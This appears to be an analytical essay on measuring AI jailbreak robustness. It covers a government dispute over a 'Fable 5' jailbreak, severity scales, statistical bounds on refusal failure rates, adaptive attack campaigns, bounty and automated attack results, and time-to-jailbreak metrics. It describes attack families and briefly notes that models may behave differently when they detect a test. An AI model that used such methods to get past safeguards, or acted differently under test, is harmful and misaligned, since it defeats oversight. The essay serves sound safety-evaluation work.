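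The exploit code also makes it harder to accept Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work. In the list of safeguards it published in July, Anthropic classed exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. The best defence of Anthropic's description is therefore that weaker models could write the same code.

The government's case began with what the model could do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the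 threat.

There is a reasonable argument for precaution. Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos-level abilities from the public, so a gap of unknown size in them could be serious, and attackers could use it during the time it took to measure. But although officials had evidence that the model was very capable and that its safeguards could be bypassed, this didn't show that the bypass gave access to the model's most dangerous capabilities. Nothing that Anthropic or the press described from Amazon's report showed that either.

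Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company. Confirmed use would have made the matter more urgent, but it would not by itself have shown how much the jailbreak could get the model to do.

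Katie Moussouris, a security expert who built Microsoft's first programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and the model had done what it was supposed to do. Anthropic later gave a slightly different explanation, describing the behaviour as a borderline case within the classifiers' safety margin. By that account, the safeguard failed, because it let through something it was set to block, but this did no serious harm.

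The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and the company doesn't say how many attempts or variants it is based on. The fix also doesn't establish which component was originally at fault, since a new classifier can block requests that the model's own training should have led it to decline.

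Anthropic also reports that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Their assessment supports Anthropic's view of the system as a whole. The government's decision to restore access does not settle the argument about the jailbreak, because it could have made the same decision whether the original danger was minor or the new classifier had removed a serious one.

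### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed scale for comparing their readings. CNAS proposed one on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic outlined its own four days later. In July, after working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it published a fuller draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). In November, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, released version 1.0 of a very similar framework.

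| What the scale assesses | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope | Universality |
| How little effort and skill it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate score |
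| How easily others can obtain it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks | No separate score | No separate score | Depth |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a security expert would score high on capability gain, but it would score low on ease of weaponization if only an expert in language models could operate it.

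Under Anthropic's draft, a grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the grader assigns CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, graders can raise the calculated level, for instance when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

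Because capability gain depends on what other tools can do, the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A severity score therefore needs a date, even if the model has not changed.

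The Forum's version grades each component from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, and it reaches three when the jailbroken model performs about as well at cyberattacks as a model without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Amazon technique would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, however easy it was to use, if it could only ever produce what weaker models produce. If it could also uncover vulnerabilities that no other model finds, the gain would be positive, and its simplicity would raise the total. A grader would need results from harder tasks to tell which is the case.

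A common scale still leaves open who should do the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS framework, but they want researchers to be able to appeal a developer's score to an independent expert, and eventually want an outside organisation to grade all submissions. None of the three scales records which component failed or why, so two jailbreaks with the same score may need different repairs.

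## What failed attacks establish: upper bounds on the failure rate

None of the 520 fixed prompts in the invented test record got a harmful answer, but a system that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in a thousand would still refuse all 520 about 59% of the time. The testers can conclude only that the failure rate (the share of such prompts that get a harmful answer) is probably not high, because a high rate would almost certainly have produced at least one failure.

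### Deriving the bound

Suppose that the testers drew each prompt independently from a large population of prompts, and that the system would fail on a share p of that population. It then refuses each prompt with probability 1 − p, and it refuses all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

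For 520 prompts, the upper bound p is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A system with that failure rate would give about 5,700 harmful answers per million requests of the same kind.

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. For 520 prompts, this gives 0.58%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three and usually cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming to have had no deaths or complications.

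The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which so few failures would be rare. With no failures, it reduces to the formula above. One failure in the 520 prompts would have given a 95% upper limit of 0.91%. A two-sided interval divides the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit for zero failures to 0.71%, so a report should state which version it uses. The lower limit for zero failures is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation, since it can take a very large number of samples to show that a small failure rate is above zero.

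### Reading the bound correctly

The 95% means that, over many tests, the method will give a bound at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that this particular system's rate is below 0.57%. To calculate such a probability, the testers would also have to state how likely they thought each rate was before the test.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for false alarms by detectors of AI-written text, and requires testers to fix the number of trials in advance. Choosing what to report after seeing the results can make the bound far too low. For example, a system with a failure rate of 0.57% has a 5% chance of producing no failures on any one set of 520 prompts. If a developer ran ten such sets and reported only the best, there would be about a 40% chance that the reported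 set had no failures.

The bound also depends on what share of harmful answers the judge catches. If it catches only 90% of them, the bound rises from 0.57% to 0.64%, and if it catches half, the bound is 1.15%. Adjusting the bound this way allows for missed successes when none were observed, which the usual correction can't do because it starts from the observed rate.

People also misuse upper bounds by treating them as estimates. A system that refused all of 100 prompts has a bound of about 3%, while one that refused all of 2,100 has a bound of 0.14%, but the difference comes entirely from the size of the tests. Averaging bounds causes a similar problem. If a developer tests ten equally common categories of harm with 520 independent prompts each and sees no failures, the average of the ten bounds is 0.57%, but the combined result, 0 of 5,200, supports a bound of 0.058% on the average rate.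 *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about both errors. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that a deliberately pessimistic figure can lead to worse decisions later, and recommend using all available information about the rate instead.

### When prompts resemble each other

The 520 prompts in the invented record aren't independent, because the testers built them from 26 templates with 20 variants each. If the system refuses one variant, it will probably refuse others from the same template, so the remaining 19 provide less information than 19 unrelated prompts would.

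Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 (variants are unrelated) to 1 (all variants of a template have the same outcome). If the overall failure rate is 1%, even a correlation of 0.1 means that once one variant of a template has worked, another has about an 11% chance of working.

A beta-binomial model can take this into account. It gives each template its own failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the model for repeated attacks on one request. Applying it to templates takes four steps:

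1. The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b. Its mean is p = a/(a + b), and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). With ρ = 0.1, a + b must be 9, so a = 9p and b = 9(1 − p).
2. The chance that the system refuses all 20 variants of one template is the product of 20 terms, (1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × … × (1 − 9p/28).
3. If the templates are independent of each other, the chance of refusing everything is that product to the power of 26. Setting it to 0.05 means that the product for one template must be 0.05^(1/26), or about 0.891.
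4. Solving this numerically gives p = 0.0106, so the upper bound is about 1.06%.

The correlation nearly doubles the bound, from about 5,700 to about 10,600 failures per million requests. The 20 variants of each template provide about as much information as 11 independent prompts.

A common shortcut uses the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing 520 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 179 prompts, for which the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 1.66%. This bound is too high because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, and the chance of seeing no failures depends on more than the variance. Kaur calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends reporting the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound together with one from a model of the dependence.

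| Correlation within templates | Bound from the beta-binomial model | Bound from the design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.06% | 1.66% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 10.9% |

The last row treats the whole test as 26 prompts. The testers can't determine which row applies from a null result, because 520 identical outcomes contain no information about whether failures would have clustered. Resampling doesn't help either. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, notes that resampling identical clusters produces an interval of zero width, which is not evidence of zero uncertainty. The testers therefore have to take the correlation from an earlier test that produced failures, or report the bound for several plausible correlations.

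### The Claude 2 example

Repeated responses to one prompt are related in the same way, and they also make it unclear what a published figure counts. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported that the company had tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, some of them common jailbreaks, and found harmful responses in four cases. If the prompts are independent, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts that cause a failure is 0.33% to 3.09%.

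According to Kaur, however, Anthropic's model card also says that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The four cases are prompts, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If each of the four prompts produced at least one harmful response and the other prompts produced none, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Users receive individual responses, so they may care most about this rate, but readers can only narrow it to a fivefold range. The card also says that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

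Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. Anthropic has since published intervals for some rates. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points.

### Why a clean run says less about rarer harms

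An upper bound shows which failure rates the test makes implausible. A decision maker may also want to know how much a test with no successful attacks should change their mind, and Kaur's preprint uses likelihood ratios to answer this. Readers might reasonably be cautious about the preprint's recommendations, because Kaur is its only author and works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. But Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, and readers can check it with a calculator.

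Kaur compares two hypotheses: the failure rate is at some worrying level, or it is half that level. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean run under the worrying rate divided by its chance under the lower rate:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − worrying rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds of the worrying rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. With 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.073, and the odds fall by a factor of about 14. With a worrying rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, because a clean run is likely under either hypothesis. The following table assumes that the prompts are independent.

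| | Worrying rate 1% | Worrying rate 0.1% | Worrying rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system with this rate passes 520 prompts cleanly | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| Probability of the worrying rate after a clean run, starting from 50% | 7% | 44% | 49% |
| Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Clean prompts needed to cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
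| Clean prompts needed for a 95% upper bound at the worrying rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The test has to be about ten times larger for each tenfold drop in the rate. How far the odds should fall depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need the odds to fall a hundredfold, which at a rate of 1% takes 915 prompts without a failure.

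The figures also depend on comparing the worrying rate with half that rate. If the alternative were a tenth of it, reducing the odds of a 1% failure rate tenfold would take 255 prompts rather than 458. Correlation also weakens the evidence. For the invented record, a within-template correlation of 0.1 means that a clean run reduces those odds about fourfold instead of fourteenfold.

Kaur then asks when a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with exactly one failure. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at a worrying rate of about 0.13%. At 0.1%, a clean run divides the odds of the worrying rate by 1.3, while one failure multiplies them by 1.5, so the failure is slightly stronger evidence. At 1%, the clean run is stronger and divides the odds by 14. One failure also divides them, by about 7, because a system with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, while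 one with half that rate would fail two or three times. One failure in 520 prompts favours the lower rate whenever the worrying rate is above about 0.27%.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur argues that a clean run can provide only limited reassurance because testers can run only so many prompts. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest change in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000.

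That boundary depends on the assumed budget. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* alone reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, although attempts that share methods and requests are not independent. The boundary also depends on what the judge counts as a failure, since a judge that flags borderline answers raises the measured rate and makes it easier to test. Kaur doesn't claim that any real category of harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unknown. For a category that does, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit applies to prompts fixed in advance. For an adaptive attacker, each campaign is one trial and can provide far more evidence than a single prompt.

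Developers can sometimes learn more from the same prompts by estimating how likely each one is to produce a harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, even for prompts the model usually refused. They found that the highest of these probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of prompts increases. Their method transforms the ten highest values, fits a line to them, and extends the line to much larger numbers of prompts.

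They tested this on automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that would appear among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Although a factor of ten is a wide margin, a count of zero successes can't produce such a forecast. But the method relies on the pattern continuing beyond the tested prompts, and most of the experiments used the probability of a particular output or keyword as a stand-in for a harmful answer.

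### From test prompts to real use

Companies usually want to know how often refusals will fail after release, when a model may process billions of requests a day. The bound of 0.57% applies to those requests only if they are drawn from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues also assume this, and any calculation that treats the test as a random sample of future requests depends on it.

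NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of it. In NIST's example, some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Real use may also include requests unlike anything in the benchmark, and even the larger margin does not account for those.

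Failed attacks place no upper bound on the failure rate in use without some assumption that links test prompts to real requests. A system could refuse every harmful request in English and answer every harmful request in Welsh. A test with English prompts would never find a failure, and the bound for English prompts would be correct however small it got. But if every harmful request after release were in Welsh, the failure rate in use would be 100%, and no amount of testing in English could rule this out.

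The assumption doesn't have to be that the two populations are identical. The following weaker assumptions also work:

- At least 95% of real harmful requests come from the same population as the test prompts, and nothing is known about the rest. In the worst case the system fails on all of the rest, so the bound is 0.95 × 0.57% + 5%, or about 5.5%.
- No kind of request is more than three times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use can then be at most three times the rate in the test, which gives a bound of about 1.7%.

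In the first case, the 5% of unfamiliar requests accounts for nearly all of the bound, so a test with ten times as many prompts would barely lower it. Testers would do better to find out what the unfamiliar requests look like. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* described the prompts in an internal safety test as "a large representative set of harmful prompts". Calling the set "representative" makes the linking assumption, which needs its own evidence.

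Kaur looked for such evidence by comparing prompts from two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using the words and word pairs in the prompts and using numerical representations of their meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (about 0.18 against 0.057 for words, and 0.19 against 0.055 for meaning).

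This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur acknowledges that the collection represents ordinary use, not the deliberate attacks that matter most for severe harms. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary conversations and still closely resemble what attackers send. To check, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. Similar wording is also only a rough guide, because two differently worded requests may be equally likely to get past the system.

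There is some direct evidence that results carry over poorly to new kinds of harm. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied how well test results identify the safest model in a group. They picked the model with the lowest harm rate on part of a benchmark, then compared it with the model that did best on the remaining requests. When they split the requests at random, the chosen model's harm rate on the remaining requests was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best model's, depending on the number of models in the group. When the remaining requests came from categories of harm not used in the choice, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. The experiment measured how far the chosen model fell short of the best one and did not test a bound on refusal failures, but the same change in the requests could easily make such a bound misleading.

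### Are benchmarks worthless, then?

Kaur argues that ignoring benchmarks altogether would be an overcorrection, even though 520 refusals are consistent with thousands of failures in a million requests and may not apply to real requests. A system that fails on 1% of independently drawn prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of passing 520 of them, so a clean run is strong evidence against a rate that high. Even with a within-template correlation of 0.1, the chance of passing is only about 6%. Such evidence is useful for common kinds of harm and takes little effort to get.

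Kaur draws a comparison with medicine, where small trials without observed side effects once counted as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators demanded larger trials with plans fixed in advance. They still considered trials informative, but limited the claims about a drug to what the size of the trial could support.

A test of 520 prompts with no failures can support the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts, but it is too small to show that the system is safer than a competitor. If one model's failure rate is 1% and another's is 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is about 23%.

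The objection is strongest for rare and catastrophic harms, where a test with no failures barely changes the estimated odds, and for public benchmarks that developers may have trained their models to pass. If a model was trained this way, the test prompts are easier for it than new prompts of the same kind, so the bound is too low even for the population of prompts it is supposed to describe. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret, which would help with the benchmark problem but would not make rare harms easier to measure.

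## Adaptive attackers and limited testing effort

A fixed list of prompts represents an attacker who never learns from a refusal. In the invented test record, the system refused all 520 fixed prompts, but one of the five experts, who could all adjust their approach after each response, got past its refusals. Readers need to know how many separate tests the experts ran to judge how strong that evidence is.

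### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Suppose an expert sends 100 prompts in one campaign, writing each after reading the earlier responses. The prompts are then not independent draws from any population. All 100 may fail because the expert is wrong about where the system is weak, or, if the expert is learning, the 90th has a much better chance than the first. The expert also stops once a prompt works, so even a successful campaign usually contains many failures and one success.

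Kaur therefore counts the 100 prompts as one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these statistics in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

If each of the five experts in the invented record sent 100 prompts, a tester who counted prompts would report 1 success in 500. The 95% interval would end at about 1.1%. Counting campaigns instead gives 1 success in 5 and an interval of about 0.5% to 72%. Both intervals come from the same formula, but the first treats 500 related prompts as independent. If all five experts had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns would still have been 45%. Bringing that bound below 10% would take 29 campaigns without a success.

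Five experts who share notes or rely on the same automated tool will tend to miss the same weaknesses, so their campaigns provide less evidence than five independent ones.

### What a failed campaign is worth

Although five campaigns give a very wide interval, a single failed campaign can be stronger evidence than thousands of refused prompts. Its value depends on how often such campaigns succeed against a vulnerable system and how often they succeed against an acceptable one. (An acceptable system here is one that the testers would be content to release, and it may still fail occasionally.) A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is vulnerable by this ratio:

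(1 − success rate against a vulnerable system) ÷ (1 − success rate against an acceptable system)

Kaur gives some illustrative rates, which are not measurements of any real procedure.

| Success against a vulnerable system | Success against an acceptable system | Effect of one failed campaign | Effect of five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Odds fall 9-fold | Odds fall about 59,000-fold |
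| 90% | 85% | Odds fall 1.5-fold | Odds fall 7.6-fold |
| 90% | 90% | No change | No change |

One failed campaign from the first row is as much evidence as about 4,400 refusals of fixed prompts, if the worrying failure rate is 0.1% and the alternative is 0.05%. It is also stronger evidence than five failed campaigns from the second row. The attackers in both rows beat vulnerable systems equally often, so a high success rate against such systems doesn't by itself make an attacker's failures informative.

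In the invented record, one campaign succeeds and four fail. If such campaigns succeed 90% of the time against vulnerable systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, the success multiplies the odds that the system is vulnerable by 9 and the four failures divide them by 6,561, for a net 729-fold drop. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the odds fall about fivefold. If they are 50% and 10%, the odds fall by a factor of about two. The same five campaigns could therefore be nearly conclusive evidence or very weak evidence, and the record doesn't contain the success rates needed to tell which.

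Testers can estimate the first rate by running the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable. Without one, a null result could mean that the system is robust, that the experts were not very good, or that a mistake in the setup blocked every attack. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against those models.

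A positive control needs several campaigns too. If five out of five succeed, the lower 95% bound on the true success rate is still only 55%. If campaigns succeed at that rate against unacceptable systems and at 10% against acceptable ones, a failed campaign halves the odds that a system is unacceptable. With a 90% success rate against unacceptable systems, it would divide those odds by nine. The control should also be about as hard to break as the systems that worry the testers, since success against an old model with well-known weaknesses doesn't show that the experts could find a subtle one. Kaur adds that if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the measured success rate could be too high for the real target.

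The rate for acceptable systems is harder to measure because testers would need a system they already know is acceptable. An upper limit on that rate is enough for a cautious calculation because it gives the least evidence a failed campaign could provide.

### Paying people to break Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of human attacks on four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, including the exchange classifier and the later design with a probe. Participants in a bounty programme received access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They had to find one technique that would get detailed answers to all eight. The maximum reward for the two later versions was $35,000.

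For each question, language models wrote a rubric of important details based on answers from a model without safeguards. A response passed if it included at least half as many of these details as the unguarded model's answer. The researchers called a technique a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Passed on all eight questions |
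|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues compare rates per attempt because the versions received different amounts of testing. By that measure, the production version was the most robust.

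However, the rates depend on very few discoveries. If techniques that pass on all eight questions were as common for the production version as for the oldest one, testers would find 1.1 on average in 198,000 attempts, and none about 32% of the time. At the oldest version's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, they would find 3.7 on average in the same number of attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume a constant rate of discovery per attempt. Attempts by the same person are related, so chance could explain more of the difference between versions than the calculations imply. The results point towards an improvement, but there are too few discoveries to establish its size.

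The oldest version is a rough positive control. Participants in the programme found four techniques that defeated it completely, so they could find such failures when they existed. But the comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic later replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and put the classifiers around a different model. Cunningham and colleagues expect the change of model to matter little, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

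The paper also doesn't give the number of participants. The 1,736 hours would average 87 hours each for 20 people but under nine for 200, in which case most would have given up long before the 30 hours that the successful attack needed. Many short attempts, even if they add up to a large total, are weak evidence about what an attacker could do if willing to work for a month.

Results against the two-stage version depended heavily on who attacked it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a technique that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore sound evidence about those participants but a poor guide to what a stronger team could do. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable success against the production version, but they also don't describe a comparable attempt.

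### Automated attacks on three Claude models

Automated attackers make it possible to run thousands of campaigns. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. Its four families of attack differ in how much the attacker learns from the target:

- In tree search, an attacker model develops several candidate prompts at once, drops the weak ones and builds on the others.
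- In iterative refinement, the attacker model rewrites a prompt after each refusal.
- In one-shot persuasion, it rewords the request once and gets no feedback.
- Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates, are the same whatever the target does.

The table below shows the share of attempts that at least four of five AI judges confirmed as harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
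|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Tree search's success rate against Fable 5 is more than a hundred times that of fixed disguises. Part of the gap arises because each tree search counts as one attempt, while the six disguises of a request count as six. Disguises worked on at most 0.22% of the 7,826 requests, assuming every success involved a different request, while tree search worked on 5.02%. A test using only fixed disguises would still have missed most of the failures that an adaptive attacker could find.

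Only the last row compares all three models on the same requests with the same families of attack. On this measure, Fable 5 was the most robust and Fable 5.1, the newest, was the least. Fable 5 remained the most robust however many judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did worst when one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 did worst when three or more were required.

The models also differed in how often they returned any text. Opus 4.8 did so in 91.0% of the matched attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among attempts that returned text, the success rates for tree search were similar: 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The success rates for persuasion still differed, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

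This adjustment helps explain the results, but the unadjusted rates are the right measure of how often attacks succeed, since an attacker gains nothing from an empty response. The adjusted rates can also mislead, because the prompts that Fable 5 answered may have been easier or harder to resist than those Opus 4.8 answered.

A more serious problem with comparing Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that the researchers used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so the higher success rate could come from a better attacker. They argue that a better attacker should have raised all the rates by roughly the same factor. Instead, the rate rose about 18-fold for persuasion but less than twofold for tree search, and tree search became less successful on requests related to child safety.

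That argument is only partly convincing. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, while tree search gives a weaker writer several chances. A better writer could therefore improve persuasion much more than tree search. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would help settle the question, but the researchers have not done this.

All the rates may be too low, because the five judges saw only responses that an automated scorer had flagged. But the researchers didn't reproduce the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a company might add in deployment, and these would lower the success rates. The ranking also varies with the type of request. For cybersecurity requests, the combined rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8 and no more than 1.17% for either Fable model.

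An average can hide even larger differences between attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues ran 30 replicated attacks against GPT-5.1. The average success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks overturned the published results for earlier defences.

### Hours to first success

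If skilled attackers eventually break every system, testers can still compare systems by how long each takes to break. For example, they might report that a particular team needed seven hours to find its first universal jailbreak. Measuring time distinguishes between systems that would all score 100% on a count of successful campaigns.

The UK AI Security Institute has used this measure in its work with developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of its testing team, compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

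The two times measure slightly different things. Against the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes included little or no discovery. If someone published an attack that worked on the second model, the next team might need only 10 minutes for that model too.

The figures are also statistically uncertain if each comes from one campaign. Assuming a team has the same chance of success in every hour, a campaign that takes seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If the two systems were equally hard to break, a gap of at least 42-fold between single campaigns would arise about 5% of the time. The second model was therefore probably harder to break, but the figure of 40 is very uncertain. Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

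An estimate of the effort needed to jailbreak a model should also specify the category of harm. For one model that Davies describes, jailbreaking took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes such differences mainly to developers' investment in particular safeguards. More capable models did somewhat better in a contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, but the effect was small compared with the gains from targeted work on safeguards. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours.

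The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks is rising for certain models and categories, and that the Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute also developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI later updated those safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked, so the six-hour figure applies only to the earlier version.

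A test that took seven hours and another that took six may have involved different safeguards, staff and tools, so the two figures don't show that progress has stalled. To make such figures comparable, testers would have to state who did the work, what they already knew, which automated tools they had and how many campaigns they ran. FAR.AI's measure in dollars can include computing costs, which hours of human work leave out.

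Time to first success also applies only to the first person who succeeds, since anyone who gets a working prompt can skip the search. The difficulty of finding an attack protects a system for as long as the attack stays secret or until the developer blocks it. Attackers' methods improve too, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences do.

### A proof that some jailbreak always exists

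Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues on mathematical grounds that no system can be completely secure. NIST, where he is a scientist, summarised the result in June 2026 by saying that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. He uses "guardrails" more broadly than usual, to include safety training as well as separate filters.

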